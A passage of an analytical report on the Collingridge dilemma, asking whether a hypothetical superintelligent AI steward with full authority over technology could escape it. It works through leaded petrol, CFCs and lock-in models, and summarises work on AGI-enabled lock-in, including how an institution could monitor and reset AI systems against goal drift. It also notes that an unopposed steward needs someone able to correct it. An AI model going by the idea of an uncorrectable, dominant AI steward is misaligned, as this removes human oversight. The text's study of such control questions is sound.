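# The Collingridge dilemma for a superintelligent steward of technology

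## What the dilemma says and what a single steward would change

The dilemma of control, or Collingridge dilemma, is a problem in the governance of technology that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, stated in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, a society must know about them and be able to change the technology, but Collingridge thought that a society can seldom do both at once. A young technology is easy to change, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that later writers on responsible innovation cite this passage far more readily than they engage with the rest of the work.

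Collingridge had in mind societies with modest foresight, where ministries, firms and voters share power. A society could in principle hand its choices about technology to a single superintelligent AI system that forecasts far better than any human and has the authority to enforce its decisions. Whether the dilemma would still apply to such a society depends on what causes each half of it.

Collingridge's own example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil or the effects on social life. Those effects are now well known, but cars are hard to change. Collingridge called the 1908 predicament the "prediction horn" of the dilemma, in which nobody can foresee a new technology's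 effects well enough to justify controlling it. He called the present predicament the "control horn", in which a mature technology is slow and expensive to change.

On 20 July 1908 several members of the House of Commons pressed John Burns, the minister for local government, to act against fast cars. They complained about speed, dust and damage to road surfaces (Hansard, 1908). One member wanted to refuse registration to any car capable of more than twenty miles an hour, and another wanted to ban from the roads any that could exceed fifteen. Nobody mentioned exhaust gases. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to car emissions only in the 1950s, and oil companies did not start adding lead to petrol until the 1920s. The members therefore lacked two different kinds of knowledge: the chemistry behind the smog, which no one had worked out, and the decision to add lead, which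 no one had yet made.

The same exchange suggests that less was still undecided about cars in 1908 than the example requires. One member already thought it "impossible to do away with motor cars entirely" and asked instead for tarred roads, which would have adapted the roads to cars. Burns refused to require a mechanical limit on speed because a Royal Commission had studied and rejected the idea. According to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*, that commission wanted to abolish the twenty-mile-an-hour limit for light cars and set a limit of twelve in towns and at dangerous corners. Burns had granted most of the sixty-nine applications he had received from local authorities for lower limits. So the rules for using cars were still easy to change, although it was nearly settled that cars would stay.

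### The argument in premises

Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument. Croy offers two reconstructions. One of them sorts technologies into early ones, where nobody knows what to change, and late ones, where change costs too much. The other is about what people do, and it is the more useful for judging remedies:

1. Either a society tries to foresee the effects of a technology and acts early, or it waits and reacts to the effects as they appear.
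2. If it tries to foresee them, control fails, because the forecasts are unreliable.
3. If it waits, control fails, because the technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore control fails, through bad forecasts or through rigidity.

The argument is valid in form (*p* or *q*; if *p* then *r*; if *q* then *s*; so *r* or *s*), so any escape has to deny a premise. One can challenge premise 2 with better forecasting, or premise 3 by keeping technologies easy to change. Croy instead denies premise 1, arguing that most technologies are neither wholly unforeseeable nor wholly fixed, and that people can predict their effects to some degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, but after eighty years of petrol cars its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

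Parson, a legal scholar, reaches a similar view from the record of environmental and safety regulation. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* he separates the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control and finds that each varies from case to case. A new industrial process may give off pollutants whose chemistry has been familiar for decades, so regulators can know the danger. In civil aviation, the possible failures are too many and too complex to analyze fully, but control is strong because designs are standardized, competent organizations run the system, safeguards overlap, and nobody opposes the goal of preventing crashes. The worst cases in Parson's survey are those where scientists discover a new mechanism of harm after a product is in wide use, because knowledge is then late and disputed and an industry already depends on the product. Premises 2 and 3 therefore describe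 tendencies rather than universal rules, and the tendencies are most dangerous when they coincide.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify assumptions about time, knowledge and power beneath the dilemma's premises. The first is that a technology moves from an early stage to a late one, although they note that Collingridge is vague about where either begins. The second is that control requires factual forecasts of consequences, which do not exist early on because the course of development itself depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors". The third is that somebody stands outside the technology and steers it, with enough central authority to make rules and carry them out. Liebert and Schmidt doubt that modern research and innovation fit this picture. Researchers, firms and funders shape a technology from within, and their purposes are open to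 debate long before anyone can forecast results.

Collingridge considered premise 2 secure. He believed that most attempts to solve the dilemma addressed the prediction side, for instance with Bayesian decision theory, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest expected value. According to Croy, he thought these attempts were doomed. He agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that people can never show a decision to be right and can only find out where it is wrong. If error is certain but its form is unknown, it is better to make errors easy to correct than to try to forecast them. He therefore addressed the control side, favoring corrigible decisions, whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct easily. Croy objects that identifying such decisions also requires some prediction.

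Collingridge meant the dilemma as a problem to be managed, not as a proof that control is impossible. According to Genus and Stirling, his proposals for overcoming the obstacles included keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to large ones, and exposing experts to criticism.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much greater intelligence could help with prediction depends on what knowledge is missing. Decision theorists compare options by expected value, Σ *pᵢvᵢ*, which they calculate by listing an option's possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and adding the results. Someone making this calculation may not know all the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or their values.

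Under *risk*, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and has well-founded probabilities for them. An insurer of an established type of airliner is in this position, because decades of flights supply an accident rate.

Under *uncertainty*, we can list the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for assigning them probabilities. Before the particle collider at Brookhaven started running, some physicists asked whether collisions of heavy nuclei might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. The feared outcome was clear, but Parson recounts that experts disagreed about whether it deserved serious study, and that comparisons with better-known processes gave only weak upper bounds on its probability.

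Under *ignorance*, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, which are very stable gases, in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in the 1970s that chlorine from these gases destroys the ozone layer. Even a careful manufacturer in 1950 would not have considered this harm, let alone judged how probable it was.

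A committed Bayesian will say that the line between risk and uncertainty is soft, since one can always put a number on a degree of belief. Ignorance is harder to treat this way. One can reserve some probability for "something else", but the number doesn't indicate what to look for or what to change. Croy separates two senses in which Collingridge used the word "ignorance". The first is an inability to list all possible future states of the world. The second is an inability to predict a technology's effects well enough to warrant controlling it. The prediction horn requires only the second, which is a much weaker condition. The Brookhaven physicists were ignorant in this second sense, although they knew exactly what they were afraid of. Even a forecaster who could list every possible harm of a new technology might be unable to say which of them justified a ban.

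### An order and its steward

In this report, an order is a society that keeps its institutions and aims stable over a very long time. The steward is a superintelligent AI system, or a group of them, that decides for the order which technologies its people develop and use. No such system exists, and no government has proposed to set one up.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make a serious case that a society could remain stable for that long. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The result would be a lock-in, a state in which some feature of society has become very unlikely to change.

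The argument is that AI could remove the causes that have brought down regimes in the past. Rulers die and their successors want other things, but an AI system need not age, and its operators can copy it. Written constitutions don't cover situations their drafters never imagined, but an institution could store whole artificial minds that understand its purposes and consult them when a new case arises. If the institution keeps many copies of the stored data, the chance that random errors corrupt most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. If it also spreads the copies around the world, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Armies and police forces sometimes change sides, but an institution could staff them with AI systems that share its aims.

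The weakest point is that an AI system has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that for important decisions the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, tell them only what the decision requires, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. It could frequently reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state, and have supervisors with less exposure to whatever might change a system's goals monitor them.

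All this rests on two large assumptions. The first is that the AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue the goals their makers intended. The second is that the institution has uncontested economic and military dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. The claim concerns feasibility and leaves open how likely anyone is to build such an institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the parts about storing information and fending off rivals solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift.

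Their confidence does not fully extend to an order under a superintelligent steward. They have roughly human-level AI in mind, and they expect the systems that do the testing to be about as capable as the systems under test. They count it as an advantage that nobody would need to align systems much more capable than people. Relying on a steward that can foresee what humans cannot would give up part of that advantage. The scenario therefore assumes more than their argument establishes. It does so because if a steward that is aligned, dominant and superintelligent still faces the dilemma, a steward in a less favorable position will too.

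### Why a stable society still faces the dilemma

New technology can destabilise even a society built to last, and *AGI and Lock-in* lists technology among the causes of instability. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and so values that accepted hierarchy probably spread. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Changes of this kind would end only at technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the point at which all major technologies that can be invented have been invented. Until then, each new technology may change the society that the order exists to preserve.

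Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the danger could fade well before technological maturity. If one coalition is already dominant and commands any number of loyal AI systems, they find it implausible that a new invention would let a powerless faction overthrow it. They also doubt that technological progress alone would shift the values of the AI systems in charge very much. Both points are reasonable, but they concern who rules and what the rulers want, while Collingridge was concerned with harm that nobody intends. The gases that thinned the ozone layer gave no faction an advantage, and a dominant institution with perfectly stable values could have approved them.

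Staying faithful to the original aims also doesn't settle what the steward should do about an invention. Suppose the founders of a political order instructed the steward to keep collective decisions democratic, and someone then invents a device that lets people share moods directly. The device might leave every election in place and still change what it means for a voter to make up their mind. The steward would have to decide whether the result still counts as democracy. It might be unable to tell until millions of people had lived with the device for a generation, and by then they might not want to give it up.

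Small risks add up over time. If each new technology carries an independent chance *p* of doing damage that the order cannot survive, the chance of surviving *n* technologies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the order has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand technologies. These figures are only illustrative, since real technologies are neither independent nor equally dangerous. But an error rate that a government in office for five years would hardly notice could be fatal to an institution meant to last a million years. The order could halt progress altogether, an option that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention, but they add that a civilization that stopped too early might be unable to leave the Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

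A single steward would most directly change the dilemma's assumption about power, because it would come much closer to being the outside controller that Liebert and Schmidt find unrealistic in modern societies. Its greater intelligence would affect the assumption about knowledge. Neither change reaches every source of the dilemma, as the history of the car shows. A better chemist might have worked out the origins of smog in 1908. The decision to put lead in petrol was unpredictable partly because it belonged to companies that had not yet faced the choice, whereas a steward would make that decision itself. How ordinary people rearranged their lives around the car depended on millions of choices that no single actor controlled.

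The control half of the dilemma also has more than one cause. Parson mainly blames groups with an interest in keeping a technology, and a steward with enough authority could overrule them. Croy, following Collingridge, mainly blames entrenchment, the growth of other technologies and habits around the first one. A steward could order every road and suburb rebuilt, but the rebuilding would still be expensive. The question to test is therefore which parts of the dilemma come from limited intelligence, which from divided power, and which from neither.

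## Why established technologies resist change, and how much authority helps

Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a decision that proves mistaken. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought entrenchment was one of several things that raise this cost or delay the remedy, along with competition, a vicious circle in energy planning, long lead times, large scale and dogmatic experts. These work in different ways, so a steward's authority would help more with some than with others.

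### Collingridge's obstacles

Entrenchment begins when people adjust other things to a technology. In November 1978 a British transport minister told Parliament how this had happened with lead in petrol. Powerful engines with high compression need high-octane fuel, which resists igniting too early, and such fuel is harder and more expensive to make with less lead (Hansard, 1978). Below a certain lead content, carmakers would do better to build engines with lower compression. The fuel, the refinery and the engine therefore had to change together. The barrier was unplanned and arose because each industry made sensible use of what the others supplied.

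Competition can also reduce the number of options. When rival firms or states are all trying to improve the same established technology, none of them wants to spend time on an alternative, and influential people stop asking whether the shared aim is a good one.

The hedging circle is Collingridge's account of how energy planners commit a society to more and more supply. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume that demand will grow quickly. If large central power stations are their only way to meet that demand, planners have to order the stations years ahead. Once the stations are running, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. The high forecast now seems correct, and the planners forecast rapid growth again. Saving energy or building small local plants looks risky to them, because they count only a failure to meet forecast demand as an error.

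Later experience suggests that planners do lean towards high forecasts, as this account says, but that consumers don't reliably use whatever the planners build. RMI, a US energy research organization, found that over at least a decade American planners overestimated electricity demand by an average of one percentage point for each year of the forecast, so that a ten-year forecast came out more than 10 per cent too high. New Energy World reviewed over 80 British energy scenarios drawn up between 2002 and 2009 and reported that only one had considered it plausible that demand would fall as low as it later did. When demand falls short of the forecast, customers pay for idle plant.

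Long lead times delay the discovery of mistakes. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owners commit themselves for ten years before they can learn from operating it whether they chose well. Large scale makes mistakes more expensive. Collingridge looked for large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap to run per unit of output while everything goes well, and their disadvantages appear only when somebody wants to change them.

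Experts become an obstacle when they stop exposing their favoured technology to criticism. Collingridge thought experts working for large organizations and governments tend to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical. Ordinary administrative rules protect them, since one side usually has more money for research and officials can keep key facts secret. A few people can also dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whose findings in the 1930s led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure to lead.

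### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Lead in petrol was Collingridge's own example of entrenchment. He also supervised a thesis at Aston University (McEvoy, 1979) that included a case study of the removal of lead from petrol in the United States. Researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered on 9 December 1921 that tetraethyl lead prevents "knock", the premature ignition that limits an engine's power. The first leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio on 2 February 1923, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL*.

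Warnings about leaded petrol came early. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that a chemist told the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked GM about the danger, its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data. In October 1924, workers who made the additive began to hallucinate and die. At a conference in Washington the following May, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

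Leaded petrol is a poor example of the prediction horn, because experts foresaw the kind of harm before an industry grew up around it. They had no proof of harm at the low doses people would breathe in the street, and the conference left it to them to find that proof. An official committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to pay for long-term research, which the Public Health Service never carried out.

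Alcohol also prevents knock and was available as an alternative. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol. He praised the fuel there, although he estimated that making alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. After GM invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing leaded petrol as a danger to health.

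For about forty years the industry paid for all the research on the additive, and Kehoe directed the main laboratory. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and in farmers outside Mexico City, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. An outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, exposed the error. He had learned to keep lead contamination out of his samples while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that typical levels were far from natural. He and his colleagues also showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

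It took catalytic converters as well as health evidence to get lead out of petrol. GM, which had put lead into petrol, sold its interest in the additive business in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit converters to new cars to meet the Clean Air Act, and because lead ruins converters, it now needed unleaded petrol. In January 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that one unleaded grade be on general sale by July 1974. That December it also told refiners to reduce lead in all their petrol to protect health. The additive makers sued and won, but lost on appeal in 1976.

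*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how lead was removed from petrol. From the 1975 model year, new cars that needed unleaded fuel had filler openings that fit only an unleaded nozzle, so demand for lead shrank as drivers scrapped their old cars. By the early 1980s the lead content of petrol had fallen by about 80 per cent. In the final phase, refiners replaced about a third of the lost octane with other additives and most of the rest by processing the petrol differently, which eventually required new equipment. Small refiners lacked this equipment, so from 1982 the EPA let refineries trade lead allowances. Several large refiners had already invested, and came to see that strict rules would give them an advantage over smaller competitors. The limit fell to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986. By 1995 leaded fuel made up only 0.6 per cent of sales, and a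 ban for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996 (EPA, 1996).

Other countries took longer. In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP led a campaign that offered technical help, overcame resistance from local oil dealers and invested in refinery upgrades. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped selling leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country to stop, did so in July 2021.

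Physical entrenchment explains only part of why leaded gasoline lasted a century. For the first fifty years, the US government made no serious attempt to remove lead, mainly because the industry controlled the research and had put the burden of proof on its critics. Replacing the cars and refining capacity took about two decades, and most of the lead was gone after the first decade. Spreading the known solution to countries with less money and weaker regulators took the last twenty-five years. A steward could have avoided much of the delay before 1973 and after 1996, but it would still have had to rebuild the refineries.

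### Why CFCs went faster

Midgley later invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer. They too became entrenched. Manufacturers used ozone-depleting chemicals in many industrial, commercial and consumer products, as SPREP (2026), the Pacific islands' environment programme, notes. Replacing the chemicals meant redesigning refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foams, and changing how electronic parts were cleaned.

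Consumers started boycotting CFC spray cans in the 1970s, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in 1985, the same year scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs and freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 for developed countries and by 2010 for the rest. The treaty now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

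One difference from lead was that nobody controlled the evidence as Kehoe had. Independent scientists measured the ozone layer, and the hole in it alarmed the public more than a small average loss of intelligence among children had.

Producers also had more to gain from replacing CFCs than from replacing lead additives in petrol. DuPont made both. Needleman, who studied the effects of lead on children, remembered asking a DuPont representative over dinner why the company had not developed a safer petrol additive. The representative told him that DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million on the research. Needleman was a party to a bitter dispute, and the conversation took place after a good deal of wine, but the reasoning is plausible. With CFCs, the treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes, which a few large chemical companies were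 well placed to supply. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

The treaty dealt with coordination between countries too. It restricted trade with countries outside it, according to Net Zero Compare, so a country that stayed out to protect its industry risked losing customers. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries meet their obligations. For lead, nothing comparable existed until UNEP's campaign began in 2002. Governments did this without a world authority, by changing the incentives until the most powerful firms and most reluctant countries were better off switching, much as the catalytic converter had changed GM's incentives.

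The problem of foresight continued after the phase-out. Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with related gases that still did some damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The damage from CFCs also lasts long after the industry is gone. A UNEP official quoted by CSR Egypt expected Antarctic ozone to return to its pre-1980 state by about 2066, nearly eighty years after the treaty. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay global recovery by up to another decade.

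### How an early lead can settle the matter

Lead and CFCs had industries to defend them, but a technology can become hard to displace even if nobody defends it, as the economist Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

His model has two technologies, A and B, which nobody owns. People arrive one at a time and each chooses once, for good. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, the other half are of type S and prefer B, and chance decides who comes next. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as a telephone network does. If *n*_A people have already chosen A and *n*_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

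| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *a*_R + *r n*_A | *b*_R + *r n*_B |
| Type S | *a*_S + *s n*_A | *b*_S + *s n*_B |

Here *a* and *b* are what the technologies are worth on their own, with *a*_R > *b*_R and *b*_S > *a*_S, and the positive numbers *r* and *s* say how much each earlier adoption adds. A person of type S gives up B and takes A when *a*_S + *s n*_A > *b*_S + *s n*_B, which is to say when A's lead satisfies

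*n*_A − *n*_B > (*b*_S − *a*_S)/*s*.

By the same reasoning, type R switches to B once B's lead exceeds (*a*_R − *b*_R)/*r*. Between the two thresholds, the lead moves at random, with each step equally likely to go either way. Arthur proved that it is certain to cross one of them eventually, after which everyone chooses the leader and the lead only grows. Without increasing returns (*r* = *s* = 0), there are no thresholds, and the two technologies end up sharing the market.

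Suppose technology A is worth 10 to type R and 6 to type S, B is worth 8 to type R and 10 to type S, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for both types. Type S switches to A when A's lead exceeds (10 − 6)/0.5 = 8, so everyone chooses A once it leads by nine. Type R switches to B when B's lead exceeds (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4, so everyone chooses B once it leads by five. B is better for society because it is worth 9 to the average person, while A is worth 8. Yet A has a 5/(5 + 9) chance, or about 36 per cent, of reaching its lead first. On average, it takes 45 adoptions for either technology to reach the lead it needs. If A's lead later reaches 100, the next person of type S would lose 0.5 × 100 − 4 = 46 by choosing B alone.

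The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this happens much outside the model. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they examined the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly beaten August Dvorak's superior layout because typists had learned it first. They found that the main evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a poorly designed US Navy study in which Dvorak may have been involved, and that a more careful test in 1956 showed no advantage in retraining typists. In a 1995 article they added that an outcome is not inefficient merely because people regret it once they know more. To demonstrate a real failure, one has to show that a better option was known at the time and that some feasible arrangement would have secured it. They thought such cases were rare, because anyone who could see B's promise would have a reason to promote it.

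In the worked case, an owner of B could pay people of type R to choose it until its lead reached five. Even if nobody of type S turned up in the meantime, the payments would be 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5, or about 5 in total. The gain averages 1 per later adopter, so the total gain would soon exceed the payments.

Paul David, the economic historian who had made the keyboard example famous in 1985, replied that this test is too strict, because people seldom explore the alternatives to a technology that is already winning and so seldom learn what they have missed. Others offered better examples than the keyboard. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because the US Navy had developed them early for submarines, although other designs might have proved better. Bi (2020) argues that electric and ethanol cars lost to petrol despite distinct performance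 advantages. Such claims are hard to settle because nobody knows how good a rejected technology would have become if engineers had spent decades improving it.

Leaded petrol comes close to passing Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because chemists knew of an alternative and doctors had warned of the harm. But it won mainly because motorists and oil companies enjoyed the benefits while children bore much of the harm, and because its makers used their market power against rivals, rather than because of increasing returns. The dispute over Arthur's model therefore matters less for Collingridge's dilemma than it may seem. A technology can win because its users prefer it and still harm everyone else, and by the time anyone proves the harm, increasing returns will make it just as hard to abandon.

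### What full authority removes

Now suppose a steward can order any change it likes and everyone complies. Collingridge's obstacles lose some of their causes and keep others.

| Obstacle | What authority removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Owners' resistance; waiting for others to switch first | Replacing everything that depends on the technology |
| Competition | Races between firms or states within the order | Races with outsiders, if there are any |
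| Hedging circle | Separate control of supply and demand | The fear of shortage |
| Long lead times | Legal and political delay | Construction, and the wait for operating experience |
| Large scale | Pressure from firms that profit from size | Sunk capital, and the cost of one big mistake |
| Dogmatic experts | An industry's hold over research money | Errors that the steward and its advisers share |

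Failure to coordinate is the easiest obstacle to remove. In 1955 Swedish voters rejected switching from driving on the left to the right by 83 per cent to 16. Parliament ordered the change anyway, and on 3 September 1967 the whole country switched in one morning. No driver could have done this alone, however good the reasons. The government still had to alter junctions and signs, and to buy or convert thousands of buses so that their doors were on the other side.

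How much a coordinated switch helps depends on the source of the increasing returns. If a technology is useful because many people use it now, they can keep that advantage by all switching together. But if it is useful because engineers have spent decades improving it, ordering a switch cannot transfer those improvements to its rival. In the worked case, the steward could order everyone to adopt B, but B might perform badly for years.

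Switching technologies means losing the service that existing equipment would still have provided and using labour and materials to replace it. Money already spent on the old equipment is not in itself a reason to keep it. The cost of switching falls as equipment wears out, which is why the turnover of cars made removing lead from petrol fairly cheap in the United States. A steward should scrap a machine early only if the harm avoided over the machine's remaining life is worth more than the service lost. Designs that make equipment easier to replace can lower the cost whether the steward scraps it early or waits for it to wear out.

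Authority can also remove useful opposition. Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error required several interest groups to share power, each with a veto, and the history of lead gives him some support. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead. Newell and Rogers report that EPA staff, environmental groups and public health officials objected so strongly that the agency tightened the limits instead. Divided power had earlier delayed the removal of lead, when the additive makers went to court, but here it prevented a mistake. A steward that directs all research and meets no opposition would be in Kehoe's position with far more power, so somebody else has to be able to correct it.

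The hedging circle would change in a similar way. A steward that sets both the supply of electricity and the rules for using it could make almost any forecast of demand come true. It would avoid idle power stations, but it could not learn from an enforced forecast how much electricity people would otherwise have wanted.

### What may be beyond recall

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson is fairly optimistic about control. Regulators usually lag behind a harmful technology but catch up as the harm grows and engineers develop remedies. He adds that this counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly before regulators catch up. If it does, more authority does little good afterward.

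Living things that reproduce are the clearest example of a technology that a ban cannot remove. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads have since spread across much of northern Australia, and nobody has found a way to eliminate them. A ban on a machine works because people have to keep building and fuelling it, but the toads breed without human help. A steward might one day find a way to remove them, but if it used another organism to do so, it would need to be able to recall that organism too.

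Persistent chemicals do not multiply, but they remain in the environment long after people stop releasing them. Soils and sediments still contain high concentrations of lead although cars no longer emit it. Governments could dig up and clean the worst sites at great expense. Nobody has a practical way to remove CFCs from the atmosphere, so people have to wait for natural processes to destroy them.

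A technology's effects on people can also be hard to undo. Needleman and Gee describe the effects of childhood lead exposure as mostly permanent and largely untreatable, so a ban protects later children but does not cure those already exposed. Other technologies might change people in ways they come to value, such as by altering their memory or temperament. Even if the steward could reverse such a change, doing so would take away part of who they had become, and their objections would deserve more weight than those of a company defending its refineries.

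The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that even knowledge, which seems the hardest thing to withdraw, can be partly lost. They disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, because designers need tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and by working beside experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. American designers told them that equations and computer programs only approximate what happens in a bomb, so knowing when to trust them takes judgment formed over years and checked against tests. If laboratories stopped designing and testing weapons and the last experienced designers died, a later generation would have the documents but would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

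Some historical evidence supports them. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test its own until 1949. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American project. But much of the delay came from producing plutonium, which would take time even for people who had every skill. And in the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and the laboratory considered their design credible. They never had to build it, so the experiment did not test manufacturing skills. Later designers would also know that a bomb is possible, which the first ones did not.

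On this argument, an authority could make a weapon slower and more expensive to rebuild by closing laboratories and guarding materials, but it could not be sure of preventing it. The delay would be shorter in a world with superintelligent systems, since one might work out from documents and simulations what human designers had learned by practice. It would be shorter still for software, because a copied program runs without its author's skill.

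Loss of skill can also make an established technology harder to control. In a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter, Bill Kovarik notes that by the 1960s people had forgotten the many alternatives to leaded petrol known in the 1920s and 1930s. When Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began investigating alcohol fuel in 1974, he knew of no similar earlier work. People who stop practising an alternative lose some of their ability to return to it, so a steward that wanted to keep that option open would have to maintain the necessary skills even while the alternative was not in use.

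## Simulating a technology before building it

A steward that cannot make entrenched technologies easy to replace could instead try to avoid approving harmful ones. It would build a model of a technology and the society that might use it, run the model forward, and look for harm. Engineers already do something similar for bridges and aircraft. How much a simulation would reveal depends on why the harm is hidden, and the car's harms were hidden for at least four reasons.

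A simulation could miss a technology's effects for several reasons. The relevant facts of nature may be unknown, as in 1908, when nobody knew the chemistry by which sunlight turns exhaust into smog. The outcome can depend on small details, such as the chance order of early buyers, which may have helped petrol cars to beat electric ones. People also invent uses that the makers did not plan. Drivers used cars to live far from their work, which reshaped cities. And a technology may do its worst damage in combination with another that does not exist yet, as cars did with leaded petrol.

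### Facts nobody has measured

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

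The usual explanation concerns the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but a fast neutron can split it into helium, tritium and another neutron, which can make more tritium. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as its main example of a model that was too narrow even though the modellers understood the underlying theory.

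That explanation appears to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos codes and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure. They think the real reason may never be fully known, since few documents survive from the time.

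The designers did know very little about lithium-7, however. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the likelihood of one reaction that turns lithium-7 into tritium at 50 millibarns, a unit physicists use to measure how likely a nuclear reaction is. By July a Los Alamos physicist had raised the estimate to 325, close to the modern value of 302, mostly by analyzing measurements that already existed. Bates and Chadwick add that physicists already knew enough about lithium-7 in 1954 to have expected the reaction. A more intelligent designer could probably have made the July estimate before the test.

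This kind of thinking cannot fill every gap in knowledge. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, and better arithmetic would not have revealed it. A steward in Kelvin's position would need an experiment, though it would be better at choosing one. Many such experiments are cheap. A laboratory in 1950 could have studied how chlorine reacts with ozone without releasing any CFCs, if anyone had thought of a reason to do it. Experiments become expensive when an effect appears only at full scale or after decades of exposure, since no small experiment can reproduce it.

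### The chance that the argument is wrong

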